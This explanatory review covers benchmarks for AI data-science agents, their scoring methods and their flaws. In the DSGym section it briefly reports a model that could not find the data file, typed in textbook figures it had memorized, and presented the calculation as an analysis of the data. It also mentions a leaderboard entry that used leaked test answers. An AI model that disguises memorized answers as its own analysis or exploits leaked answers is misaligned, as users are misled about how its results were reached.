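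The agent has to express the same steps as a workflow built from a fixed set of 11 operators, such as one that combines tables and one that removes duplicates. PrepBench runs the workflow and checks its output in the same way.

To test the questions, PrepBench uses a simulated user with a list of the ambiguities in each task and their resolutions. It refuses requests for the finished table. The score for asking questions is

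F1 = 2 × ambiguities found ÷ (questions asked + ambiguities in the task)

An agent that asks 12 questions and finds 5 of 10 ambiguities scores 2 × 5 ÷ (12 + 10), or 45%. Asking about everything lowers the score. The best of the ten models tested, GPT-5.1-Codex, scored 51.4%.

The table shows the percentage of tasks with the correct output for four of the models, which are now about a year old.

| Starting point | Required output | GPT-5.1-Codex | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
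|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request, questions allowed | Code | 54.9 | 53.3 | 52.0 | 49.7 |
| Original request, questions allowed | Workflow | 34.6 | 22.2 | 24.5 | 30.1 |
| Clarified request | Code | 85.3 | 74.8 | 70.3 | 69.3 |
| Correct code | Workflow | 67.7 | 52.3 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

GPT-5.1-Codex got about 29% of the tasks right when it could not ask questions. Asking questions therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy it lost to ambiguity. Models that asked more questions did not necessarily gain more. DevStral 2 used over 95% of its question allowance and gained 20 points, while GPT-5.1-Codex used about 60% and gained 25.

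GPT-5.1-Codex's score of 85.3% on clarified requests may be too high, because a related model, GPT-5.1, wrote the clarified versions, and the researchers accepted a version if GPT-5.1-Codex could produce the right table from it. But clarification raised all ten models' scores by at least 27 points, so this bias does not account for the whole effect of ambiguity.

Nearly half of the ambiguities concern special cases, such as which shipping fee applies when an order meets two rules. The models were worst at detecting uncertainty about how to join two tables, because they often treated their own choice of matching columns as the intended one. In the supermarket project, an agent might link complaints to the wrong customers without recognising that the match was uncertain.

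Irregular data caused further mistakes. In over a third of the tasks, the data has problems such as mixed date formats or different spellings of a name, and a small sample of the data may not include them. Letting the agent write code to inspect the full tables raised GPT-5.1-Codex's score by 10 points but lowered the scores of GPT-4o and DevStral 2. Weaker models sometimes removed too much or skipped required steps.

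Most of the workflows that failed did not run at all. Workflows that did run were usually correct, so the low scores are better evidence that the models struggled with an unfamiliar format than that they misunderstood the code.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether workflows help people find mistakes. Sixteen people with experience of data preparation judged whether solutions were correct, and were right 72.9% of the time with code and 85.4% with workflows. This result is promising but imprecise, because the difference is only six judgements out of 48 for each format.

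### Repairing data and the meaning of governance

PrepBench leaves out repairs whose correct result can't be worked out from the data and the request, such as filling in an unknown value. *DataGovBench* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes some of these. Its 100 single-step tasks, based on 30 tables from the statistics company Statista, cover filtering, correcting, filling in missing values, removing duplicates, combining sources and labelling. Another 50 tasks combine several steps.

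The benchmark creates its damaged data by reversing the task. If the task is to remove duplicates, for instance, a language model writes a program that adds them. The agent receives the damaged table and an instruction, and has to write code that repairs the table. Each task has its own scoring program, which compares the result with the original table and gives a score from 0 to 1. The researchers checked that the original table scores 1 and the damaged one scores less than 0.3.

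The best system, the paper's own DataGovAgent running GPT-5, completed 64% of the single-step tasks and 60% of the multi-step ones, 15 and 14 points above the baselines. General-purpose agents often failed to divide a complicated instruction into steps or to correct their own errors. One of these agents, ChatDev, averaged 14.9 rounds of debugging, compared with 3.3 for DataGovAgent.

The researchers built the multi-step tasks from the 50 single-step tasks on which GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 had done worst on average. That makes the tasks especially hard for those two models, so comparing their scores with other models' scores would be slightly unfair.

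The damage is also easier to score than damage in real data, because an undamaged version always exists. When the supermarket's tills failed to record loyalty cards in March, nobody kept a correct copy of the missing records. An agent could estimate the lost purchases, but there would be nothing to check the estimate against.

Liu and colleagues define data governance as ensuring quality, security and compliance through policies and standards. The tasks in DataGovBench test only quality, so it is mainly a second test of data preparation. A governance team at the supermarket would also have to decide who may see customers' complaints, how long to keep them and whether the marketing department may use them.

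### Querying company databases

Much of a company's data is in databases rather than loose files. The Spider benchmarks test how well systems query databases in SQL, the standard query language. Spider 1.0 became widely used. Its successor, *Spider 2.0* (2024), has 632 problems based on company databases, including data from Google Analytics and the sales software Salesforce.

In one version, Spider 2.0-Snow, the agent receives a question, a description of the database and supporting documents. The databases average 812 columns, so finding the right ones is part of the task. The agent writes a query, and the scorer runs it and compares the result with the result of a reference query.

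The best model in the original paper, o1-preview, solved 21.3% of the problems. Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite* ranking has more recent scores for another version of the benchmark. The company ranks its own model first with 52.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 with 50.6%. The ranking is a weak guide to the best current performance because it comes from a vendor and leaves out agents built specially for databases.

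In *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark*, Brown (2026) tested newer models on 201 questions about the data warehouse of ClickHouse, a database company. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 76.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 11 points lower, but a full run cost $1, compared with $52 for Claude Fable 5.1. Other companies can run the same test on their own data, and would probably learn more from that than from a general ranking.

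The reference queries in Spider 2.0 are themselves often wrong. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, used an agent to look for errors in the questions and queries, and then checked its objections by hand. They found errors in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow problems with public reference queries (62.8%), and in 263 of 498 problems from BIRD (52.8%). Among the Spider 2.0 errors:

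- One question asked about the weather near a certain point, and the reference query had swapped its latitude and longitude.
- Four queries about a range of dates left out almost all of the last day.
- Seven problems required the agent to remove quotation marks from its answer, which the question did not mention.

The most common cause in both benchmarks was that the people who wrote the queries had misunderstood the data, and understanding data is one of the activities that the benchmarks test.

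To see how much the errors mattered, Jin and Zhu took 100 random BIRD problems, corrected the 48 that needed it and reran 16 agents. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order.

The researchers did not repeat this experiment for Spider 2.0, so the effect on its scores is unknown. They audited the reference queries from August 2025, and the benchmark's maintainers updated them that October. The maintainers also changed the scoring because, according to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), many problems that originally had one reference query turned out to have several valid queries with different correct results. Scores from different dates are therefore not directly comparable.

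Answering questions from a database is also easier than building or maintaining one. *DAComp* comes closer to testing that work, since some of its 210 tasks ask an agent to build a pipeline, a series of queries that turns raw sources into tables ready for analysis, or to change an existing one when the requirements change. Pipelines also have to keep working after the first run. *ArrivalBench* (2026) reports that agents' pipelines are "correct once and wrong under time", a problem that a single test on fixed data would miss.

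### Unsuitable, restricted and missing data

CoDA-Bench, KramaBench and PrepBench always supply enough data to complete the task, so an agent never gains by replying that the data cannot answer the question. In the supermarket project, the data scientist rightly concluded that the data could not show why customers left, and so ran a survey.

*An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* comes closest to testing suitability, by creating a collection of similar tables of varying quality. But suitability also depends on the question. The supermarket's card records might be good enough to compare the sizes of its stores but useless for measuring how many customers left in March. A better test could remove the required file from some CoDA-Bench tasks and give credit only if the agent reports that the data are insufficient. Another could leave the file in place but hide a fault in it that matters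 for one question and not for another.

None of these benchmarks requires an agent to negotiate access, either. If the complaints log contained medical details, the data scientist might have to explain to a legal team why she needed it, and accept a version without names. A test could give the agent a description of the log and have somebody play its owner. The score could depend on whether the agent got enough data for the analysis without asking for more than it needed.

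A closed test cannot include a real survey of customers, but experts could assess the design of one. They could check whether an agent's questionnaire contains leading questions, or would reach only former customers who still read the chain's emails, but they could not tell from the design how many people would reply or whether the replies would explain why customers had left.

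## Tests of open exploration and of whole workflows

The tests of searching and cleaning all begin with a written request. In exploratory work, the analyst also has to decide what to ask. Nobody told the supermarket's data scientist to compare opening hours, and another competent analyst might have found something different that was equally true. A scorer therefore needs a way to recognise a good finding without a fixed question.

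### Planting findings in advance

One solution is to choose the findings before creating the data. Sahu, Puri and colleagues (2024), in *InsightBench*, did this with 100 artificial tables of 500 rows each. They copied the column layouts from ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage things like IT faults, equipment and spending, and then planted patterns in some of the columns. In one table, the time it takes to resolve a fault grows steadily:

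time to resolve = 1 + slope × (date opened − first date in the data)

The other columns hold randomly chosen values or text written by a language model. Together the tables contain 475 planted insights of four types: what happened, why it happened, what will probably happen next and what to do about it.

The agent receives a table and a goal, such as analysing how unevenly incidents are distributed across categories. It chooses its own questions, writes code to answer them, and returns a list of insights and a summary. AgentPoirot, the researchers' own agent, asks three broad questions and four follow-ups to each, which gives 15 insights per table.

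A language model, Llama 3, then rates how closely the agent's insights match each planted one. The score is the average of the best rating for each planted insight. If a table had four planted insights and their best matches were rated 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the score would be 0.6. AgentPoirot's scores mentioned earlier, about 60% with a specific goal and 40% with a vague one, are averages like this. An agent could reach either score without fully matching any insight, although Rahman and colleagues describe the scores as shares of the insights recovered. Both scores date from 2024, when AgentPoirot ran on GPT-4o.

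The difference suggests that much of AgentPoirot's apparent skill at exploration came from the goal it was given. A goal about how incidents are distributed across categories already reveals which column to look at.

The score also ignores everything the agent reports beyond its best matches. False insights don't lower it, so an agent can gain by making more guesses. There is also no credit for a true insight that nobody planted. InsightBench probably contains few of these, because most of the columns without planted insights are random, but this makes the data artificial. Real tables contain many patterns, most of them useless to the client, and choosing between them is a large part of exploration.

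Sahu and colleagues did check for one kind of false finding by varying the slope of resolution times in a single table. No model reported an increase when the slope was below 0.1, and GPT-4o found it every time when the slope was higher. This is weak evidence that agents avoid false findings, since the scorer checked for only that trend and would have missed any others an agent invented.

In *InsightEval*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of 50 InsightBench entries and found further problems. Some questions referred to columns that did not exist. Some insights wrongly stated that the table contained too little data, and others were duplicates. For example, one table had two planted insights that both attributed most hardware incidents to printers, so an agent that found this pattern got credit twice.

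Their replacement has 1,000 insights for 100 tables. It keeps InsightBench's score, which is recall, and adds precision to penalise unmatched findings. Precision is the average rating of the best match for each insight that the agent reports. Suppose the supermarket's data has two planted insights: stores with shorter evening hours lose more customers, and most losses are in one region. The agent reports the first, misses the second, and adds one false claim and one true finding that nobody planted. If every match is rated 0 or 1, its recall is 1/2 and its precision is 1/3, because the true addition lowers precision as much as the false one.

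To correct for this, Zhu and colleagues have three language models judge each unmatched insight and give credit if at least two accept it. In the example, the agent would then get credit for two of its three insights. But the models judge from the goal, a description of the columns and earlier insights, which is enough to tell whether a finding is plausible but usually not whether it is true. AgentPoirot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a recall of 0.55 and a precision of 0.63, and 76.2% of its insights earned credit under the more generous rule.

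Zhu and colleagues also rewrote the goals to specify what to measure and compare. This makes the task less exploratory but the scoring fairer, since an agent no longer loses marks for exploring a sensible topic that the annotators didn't have in mind.

*DAComp* scores open-ended questions without planting anything. For each of its 100 analysis tasks, experts listed several valid ways to answer each part, and a language model grades the agent's report against the listed approach closest to the agent's own. The best agent in December 2025, which used GPT-5, scored about 51 out of 100. Agents did well at describing what had happened and much worse at explaining why or recommending what to do. But about 59% of failures were mistakes in calculation or code, so an agent that chose better questions would still often get the wrong answers. The other failures were split evenly between planning and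 interpretation.

### Tracing a business problem to its cause

An exploratory analyst should also reach similar conclusions when given the same data twice. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated supply chain running from producers through a wholesaler to stores and customers. Some producers deliver poor batches of certain products. The data does not record quality, so the agent has to infer it from deliveries, orders and sales, then list the combinations of producer and product that caused lost sales.

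The score is the number of correct combinations in the agent's list, divided by the number of distinct combinations across its list and the true one. If two combinations are at fault and the agent lists one of them and one that is not at fault, it scores 1/3. False findings therefore lower the score, unlike in InsightBench.

The researchers tested 15 configurations, most of them a model set to either low or high reasoning effort. Each configuration had five attempts under each of four conditions, for a total of 300 runs. The average score was 0.41 in the reference condition. Adding summary tables or a clearer prompt made almost no difference, but the average fell to 0.23 in a different simulation where the quality problem left weaker traces.

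To combine accuracy and consistency, the researchers propose a measure called business utility:

business utility = mean score × e^(−2.25 × CV^0.88)

CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. If two agents both averaged 0.5 but had standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.25, their utilities would be 0.37 and 0.15. The table shows averages over the four conditions for six of the configurations.

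| Model | Reasoning effort | Mean score | CV | Business utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Extra high | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | Extra high | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | Low | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

GPT-5.4 was the most accurate and the most consistent when it used the most reasoning, and mediocre when it used little. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on its low reasoning setting. Most other configurations varied so much between identical runs that a manager would have learned little from one run about how the next would go. Some runs got perfect scores, so the task was solvable.

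The order of the models below first place depends on the formula. Gemini 3.1 Pro overtakes GPT-5.2 only because of the penalty for inconsistency. The numbers 2.25 and 0.88 come from research on how people feel about losing money, and there is no particular reason to think they describe how much a company minds an inconsistent analyst. Five runs are also too few to estimate variation precisely, and the study covers a single business problem with one correct answer. Inconsistency is also less harmful if the user can see it. If five runs point to five different producers as the problem, the company can see that the results don't justify cancelling any contract.

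### Why stage scores do not add up

As calculated earlier, an agent that gets each of five independent steps right 90% of the time completes all five only 59% of the time. With ten such steps, the figure falls to 35%. In general, if each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, they all succeed with probability pⁿ. To get nine out of ten five-step projects right, the agent would need to succeed at each step about 98% of the time.

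When errors are not independent, the project score depends on how they overlap. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of five stages in 90% of projects. If it fails at every stage in the same messy 10% of projects, it completes the other 90% without a mistake. If it fails at each stage in a different 10% of projects, it completes only 50% without a mistake. The stage scores are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to calculate the project score.

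Agents can also repair their mistakes. If an agent corrects half of its errors in time, each step succeeds 95% of the time and the whole chain 77% of the time. But it has to notice the error first, and silent errors, such as linking complaints to the wrong customers, are easy to miss.

*DAComp* scores the same pipeline-building work in two ways to measure how much errors spread. GPT-5 scored 62.0 when each component was tested with correct inputs, but only 30.8 when a component got zero if anything it depended on was wrong. The second rule may overstate the damage slightly, because some earlier mistakes don't affect a component's output. In calculations by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, errors inherited from earlier components were about three times as common as new ones.

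### Complete tasks on a real computer

Most benchmarks let an agent run code directly, but in *DSAgentBench* (August 2026) the agent has to operate a computer as a person would. It sees screenshots of an Ubuntu desktop with notebooks, a code editor, a terminal, a browser and databases, and it controls the mouse and keyboard. In one version, it also gets a text description of the buttons and other elements on the screen. It can take up to 15 actions to complete each task.

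The benchmark has 275 tasks. In one, the agent loads several retail datasets, merges them by store and date, trains several models to predict weekly sales, combines the models and saves the average error to a file. A program checks the results regardless of how the agent reached them. A language model helps with the checking for about a tenth of the tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 56.7%, followed by GPT-5 with 29.8%. No open-source agent reached 1%. Three people with relevant training scored 85.1% on the same tasks.

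| Type of task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 47.8 | 73.9 |
| Exploratory analysis | 64.9 | 90.8 |
| Feature engineering | 56.8 | 91.9 |
| Modelling | 46.3 | 73.2 |
| Evaluation | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Visualisation and reporting | 42.4 | 78.8 |
| All tasks | 56.7 | 85.1 |

The rows differ in reliability. The evaluation row covers only 12 tasks, so the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the people is two tasks. Exploratory analysis makes up 43% of the benchmark and therefore strongly influences the total.

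Although the benchmark is meant to test complete workflows, 43% of its tasks involve a single stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 63.9% of the single-stage tasks and 51.2% of the tasks with several stages. If each multi-stage task consisted of two single-stage tasks with independent errors, the expected figure would be 0.639², or 41%. The actual figure may be higher because errors clustered in the same tasks, because the agent corrected some of them, or because the individual stages were easier than the single-stage tasks.

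The models whose recovery rates the paper reports seldom recovered from errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 19% of cases, GPT-5-mini in 3% and GPT-4o in under 2%. The paper gives no figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which might well have done better.

Raising the action limit from 15 to 50 also helped little, improving GPT-4o's score only from 24.5% to 25.8%. However, GPT-4o is an old model that mostly failed because it misread or misused the screen, and it could keep making the same mistakes with more actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have been a better model for this experiment. It averaged about 11 actions on the tasks it completed, so the 15-action limit may have stopped it from finishing some longer ones.

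About a third of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures also came from using the screen incorrectly. An agent that ran code directly could avoid many of these, so the 56.7% score reflects skill at computer use as well as data science. Newer models are probably better at computer use. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a score of 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of general computer use related to the framework that DSAgentBench extends. DSAgentBench did not include that model, and developers have released stronger ones since, so the best agents would probably score above 56.7% now.

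Better computer use would not fix the 58% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures that came from faulty code or reasoning. Progress on these failures may be slower. The spring 2026 update to AstaBench, a benchmark for scientific research agents, reports large gains in coding but only moderate gains in data analysis (Ai2, 2026). It also reports that GPT-5.5 still struggled with the hardest end-to-end workflows.

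### Long analyses that build on earlier answers

Clients usually make a series of requests rather than asking one large question. A marketing director might ask how many customers left, change the definition of leaving, ask what would happen under a third definition, and a week later want a chart using the first one. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can keep track of such changes. Its benchmark, LongDS, consists of 68 conversations built from Kaggle notebooks, with a total of 2,225 requests, or about 33 per conversation.

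The requests change the analysis in several ways, which the supermarket project can illustrate:

- An initial request sets something up: "Count a customer as having left after ninety days."
- An update replaces it from then on: "Use sixty days from now on."
- A counterfactual applies only once: "What would the figure be with thirty days?"
- A rollback returns to an earlier version: "Recalculate last month's figure with the original definition."

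Other requests combine these changes or rely on the current definition without repeating it. On average, the earliest result that a request depends on is 11 requests back. The agent works in one notebook throughout, and nobody corrects its wrong answers, so it may build on them later. A language model compares each answer with a reference answer.

The results below are from May 2026. The agent could take up to 40 steps per request, where a step is a round of reasoning and running code.

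| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average steps per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.45 | 118 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.50 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.56 | 170 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.72 | 115 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.97 | 133 |

The differences between the top models are small relative to the uncertainty from only 68 conversations. Across all the models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenths of a conversation. Accuracy was 44% on requests that set something up, 32% on updates, 29% on counterfactuals and 22% on rollbacks.

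The fall over time has more than one cause. Later requests depend on more earlier results, so they would be harder even for an agent that had made no mistakes. One mistake can also count many times. If the agent miscounts the departed customers in its third answer, every later answer that uses this number may be wrong too. In a sample of wrong answers, such inherited errors were the largest category. Together with forgetting earlier information and using the wrong version of the analysis, they accounted for 52% to 69% of failures, depending on the model. Forgetting was the least common of the three. The agents usually had the information they needed but applied an outdated or incorrect version of it.

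Xu and colleagues conclude that taking more steps does not necessarily help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the most steps and came third, while GPT-5.4 took the fewest and came second. Checking an earlier result is useful, but steps that build on a wrong number produce more wrong numbers, and each extra step is another chance to change something by accident.

But this comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show what would happen if the same model took more steps. Extra steps might help late in a conversation, when agents took about four fewer steps per request than early on, probably because they reused existing results instead of checking them. A better experiment would be to make one model recheck its definitions every ten requests and see whether its later answers improve.

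The researchers tried something similar by deleting all the variables in GPT-5.4's notebook once during each conversation, while leaving the conversation intact, so the agent had to rebuild what it needed. The reset slightly improved later answers in conversations that had been going badly or moderately well, but made them much worse in conversations that had been going well. Their explanation is that a reset removes wrong results along with right ones. This is plausible, but some of the pattern would appear even if resets had no effect, because a conversation that goes unusually well or badly tends to go closer to average when repeated. Sorting the conversations by their accuracy in a separate run would remove this bias.

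A better harness can also raise scores. On a sample of 12 conversations, GPT-5.4 scored 65.6% in Codex and 57.0% in the harness used for the main results. The sample was easier than the full benchmark, so the 65.6% can't be compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 48.45%. As with DSAgentBench, newer models would probably score higher.

### Agreeing the goal and maintaining the result

Even these longer tests begin after somebody has decided what the client wants. In InsightBench and DSAgentBench, the agent has nobody to ask about it. LongDS comes closest to testing a changing goal, but every request is clear enough to have one right answer. A real marketing director might say only that the number of customers who left looks too low. The data scientist would then have to find out whether he doubts the records, dislikes the definition or was hoping for a different answer.

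The tests also stop once the analysis is finished. The tasks in DSAgentBench's "Evaluation and deployment" category involve validating models, tuning their settings and running statistical tests. None requires an agent to maintain a deployed model, and each task has a time limit of 30 minutes.

Suppose the supermarket acts on the analysis and keeps its stores open later. Shopping habits change, and the weekly list of customers at risk, which relies on the old habits, starts to include the wrong people. Somebody has to notice the errors, work out whether the new hours or another fault at the tills caused them, and decide whether to refit the model. A benchmark could test this quickly by replaying a year of records one week at a time, with both the change in habits and a till fault hidden in them, and counting how many bad lists the agent sends out before it reacts. It could not test whether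 the agent's decisions worked, because customers in old records cannot respond to a new voucher.

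## Where tasks and data come from and how they differ from real work

A benchmark may need hundreds of tasks with checkable answers, and writing them from scratch is expensive. This is one reason so many tasks come from forums and competitions, where the people who posed the problems had already made some of the decisions a data scientist would otherwise have to make.

### What each source has already decided

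DS-1000 consists of coding problems from Stack Overflow covering seven common Python libraries. People who ask for help there are usually stuck on one step, and they show its input and the output they want. In the supermarket project, such a question might be how to keep only the latest row for each loyalty card, asked after somebody has already decided that the latest row is the right one.

A language model wrote the questions in InfiAgent-DABench, which *DSGym* calls DAEval. The questions have to be detailed so that a program can check the answers. One question is whether vaccination totals differ between countries that use different vaccines. It names the four vaccines, excludes countries with missing totals, and prescribes a one-way analysis of variance (a test for differences between group averages) and a significance threshold. A data scientist would normally make these choices, and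 might decide against the comparison because countries that use different vaccines also differ in wealth.

DSBench takes many of its questions from financial-modelling contests. Organisers have to rank the competitors, so they supply the figures and ask questions with definite answers. An analyst at a company would also have to judge whether the assumptions behind the figures were reasonable. DSBench's other tasks come from Kaggle competitions. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) point out in *MLE-bench* that DSBench uses a program to convert these competitions into tasks, so it leaves out those whose data do not fit a simple template. Their own benchmark, MLE-bench, uses 75 Kaggle competitions that they converted by hand.

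| Benchmark | Question | Data | Measure of success | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | One coding step | A small example | Whether the code gives the expected result | When the code works |
| InfiAgent-DABench | A calculation, often with the method | One file | A match with the stored answer | When the answer is in the required format |
| DSBench (contest questions) | Questions about a financial model | The organiser's files | A match with the stored answer | When every question has an answer |
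| MLE-bench | Something to predict | Training and test files | The competition's formula | When time runs out |

MLE-bench gives the agent the most freedom, since it can use any method that produces predictions. But none of these sources gives a representative sample of data-science work. Stack Overflow favors well-defined problems, and competitions have a similar bias because companies hold them when they already have data they can share.

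### MLE-bench and its human leaderboards

Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 completed competitions. They excluded those organised by Kaggle users, which Kaggle vets less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They rejected competitions whose grading they could not reproduce. They estimated that an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution to 22 of the final 75 in under two hours, excluding model training time, and that another 15 would take more than ten hours.

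In the standard setup, an agent has 24 hours and one graphics processor for each competition. It reads the description, trains a model and submits a file of predictions. It can check whether the file has the right format but doesn't see its score. Kaggle often keeps the original test answers private, so in those cases the researchers made a new test set, usually from 10% of the public training data. A program scores the predictions with the competition's formula and finds where the result would have ranked on the human leaderboard.

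The agent wins a medal if it ranks high enough, and the headline score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. In a competition with 2,000 teams, at least bronze goes to the top 200, at least silver to the top 100 and gold to the top 14. With 90 teams, the top 36 get at least bronze, so a medal is easier to win in a small competition.

The best agent in 2024 won medals in 16.9% of competitions. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, compare the systems that followed:

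| System | Main model | Hours | Any medal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 35.1 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 56.4 |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 65.3 |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 70.7 |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24 | 70.7 |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 | 76.0 |

These systems ran on different hardware, so the table is a better guide to overall progress than to which system is best. Pro² Agent had only one run at each time limit, and its two scores differ by four medals. It beat the median human team in 84% of competitions both with and without the second day.

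OpenAI's *mle bench*, the page with the benchmark's code and leaderboard, lists a slightly higher score of 77.8% for a system called Disarray, but marks it as having used leaked test answers. Chen and colleagues exclude such entries.

Small score differences mean even less on MLE-bench Lite, which consists of the 22 easiest competitions. Each competition is worth 4.5 points, and *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) treats differences of less than five points as noise.

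The comparison with people is also uneven. Human contestants often had weeks or months to work on a competition, while most agents have a day. But agents can use methods that did not exist when the older competitions took place. When MLE-bench appeared, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions, so the best agents have unusual breadth, but their scores do not show that they would beat a specialist in the specialist's own field. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, 2026) found that most submissions by three agents to medical-imaging challenges ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts. One of the agents, R&D-Agent, won medals in about a third of MLE-bench competitions. The newest systems might do better on the medical-imaging challenges.

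### What a medal measures

A medal can depend on a tiny difference in score. In a competition to find cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that a submission scoring 0.99996 would win no medal and rank at the 87.7th percentile. It also found that one version of an agent won gold twice as often as another, although its average percentile was 10.4 points lower. It is therefore useful to report the average percentile alongside the medal rate, because the percentile also reflects progress that falls short of a medal threshold.

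A gold medal also corresponds to very different levels of accuracy. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists three scores for each of several competitions: what an agent would get for doing nothing, what a gold medal requires, and what perfect predictions would get. In one competition, contestants predict which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer. The measure is log loss, which penalises confident mistakes and is 0 for perfect predictions. Doing nothing scores 1.096 and gold requires 0.984, so the share of the possible improvement that gold requires is

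(1.096 − 0.984) ÷ (1.096 − 0) ≈ 10%

In a competition with artificial tables, the figure is 99.7%. A gold medal for predicting people's preferences may be just as impressive, because preferences are hard to predict, but the resulting model would still often be wrong.

Some medals may not reflect skill. OpenAI lists known faults in 11 of the 75 competitions. In four, the files reveal the test answers or make a near-perfect score trivial. In one of these, the task is to predict whether strangers will grant online requests for free pizza, and a column with the giver's username reveals the outcome. In three others, the top and median scores are almost the same. OpenAI has postponed repairs to avoid invalidating existing results.

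Even without these faults, a high score would be weak evidence of how well an agent could do a job in which nobody supplies the metric. Suppose the supermarket ran a Kaggle competition to predict which customers would leave. The data scientist's first model, which flagged customers too late for the vouchers to help, might win a medal and rank above her more useful second model. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real projects often lack a clear problem statement, and that working out the data and the metric is part of the problem.

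The metric also determines which improvements count. In a company, somebody would have to decide whether another 0.001 of accuracy was worth a model that took twice as long to run. In MLE-bench, an agent has reason to keep improving accuracy until time runs out. AIDE, the most successful of the three harnesses in the original study, kept prompting the model to improve its solution, while the other two tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes.

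A high MLE-bench score is therefore strong evidence that an agent can build and improve a model once somebody has defined success. As Testini and colleagues note, scoring only the final result also lets agents succeed by methods that people would not use. To test whether an agent can define success itself, a benchmark could give it the organiser's reason for holding the competition, hide the scoring formula, and still score the predictions with that formula. The fall in the score would suggest how much the agent had relied on the formula. Some of the fall would be unfair, because an agent might choose a different but equally sensible measure. Experts would therefore have to review its choice.

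### Answering without the data

*DSGym*, published in January 2026, found that models can answer some questions without opening the file. It tested models on questions from three benchmarks and withheld the files. Average performance fell by 40.5% on QRData, which tests statistical and causal reasoning, by 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and by 86.8% on DAEval.

The paper's text does not specify whether these drops are relative or in percentage points. If a model scored 60% on QRData with the files, a relative drop of 40.5% would leave it with 36%, while a drop of 40.5 points would leave 19.5%. The relative reading is more plausible. Most of the larger models score around 90% on the cleaned version of DAEval, so a relative drop of 86.8% would leave about 12%, while a drop of 86.8 points would leave only about 3%, which hardly fits the paper's claim that agents kept "substantial accuracy" without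 the files.

Guessing accounts for some of the remaining accuracy. QRData includes multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks at random between two options is right half the time. If a question has k options and a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, then

share known = (accuracy − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

A model that scores 60% on two-option questions without the files would know the answer to only 20% of them if it guessed on the rest. The paper gives no baseline for guessing, so the drops do not show how often models knew the answers. Guessing may also help explain why DAEval had the largest drop, since many of its answers are exact numbers, which are hard to guess.

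To remove such questions, the researchers ran five models without the files and called a question shortcut-solvable if at least three answered correctly. But this filter can discard good questions by chance. If five models guessed independently, at least three would be right 50% of the time with two options, 21% with three, and 10% with four. Real models tend to make similar guesses, so the true rates could be higher or lower. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order would help distinguish knowledge from lucky guesses.

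The researchers also removed faulty questions by hand. Judging by the scores they then report, about 181 of DAEval's 257 questions and about 251 from QRData remained. Removing the shortcut-solvable questions lowered every model's score on QRData, by up to about 21% in relative terms, with the largest drops among smaller open models. Scores would have fallen somewhat even if all the models had used the files, because questions that models can answer without data are probably easier than average with data too.

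Two examples show different kinds of shortcut. When asked whether a variable called "smoke" was numerical or categorical, a model correctly inferred from the name that it was categorical. Another question was whether more migraine patients became pain-free after acupuncture or after a control treatment. A model searched for the missing data file, couldn't find it, and used results it had memorized from a statistics textbook, in which 10 of 43 patients in the treatment group and 2 of 46 in the control group became pain-free. It typed these numbers into its code and calculated the percentages, so its work looked like an analysis of the data.

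The filter treats both answers as shortcuts, but the first draws on knowledge that is a legitimate part of expertise. An experienced data scientist would also guess that "smoke" was categorical, and would open the file to check. Prior knowledge also helps her notice suspicious results. Removing every question that models can answer from prior knowledge leaves a set in which the obvious answer, which is often right in real projects, is wrong unusually often.

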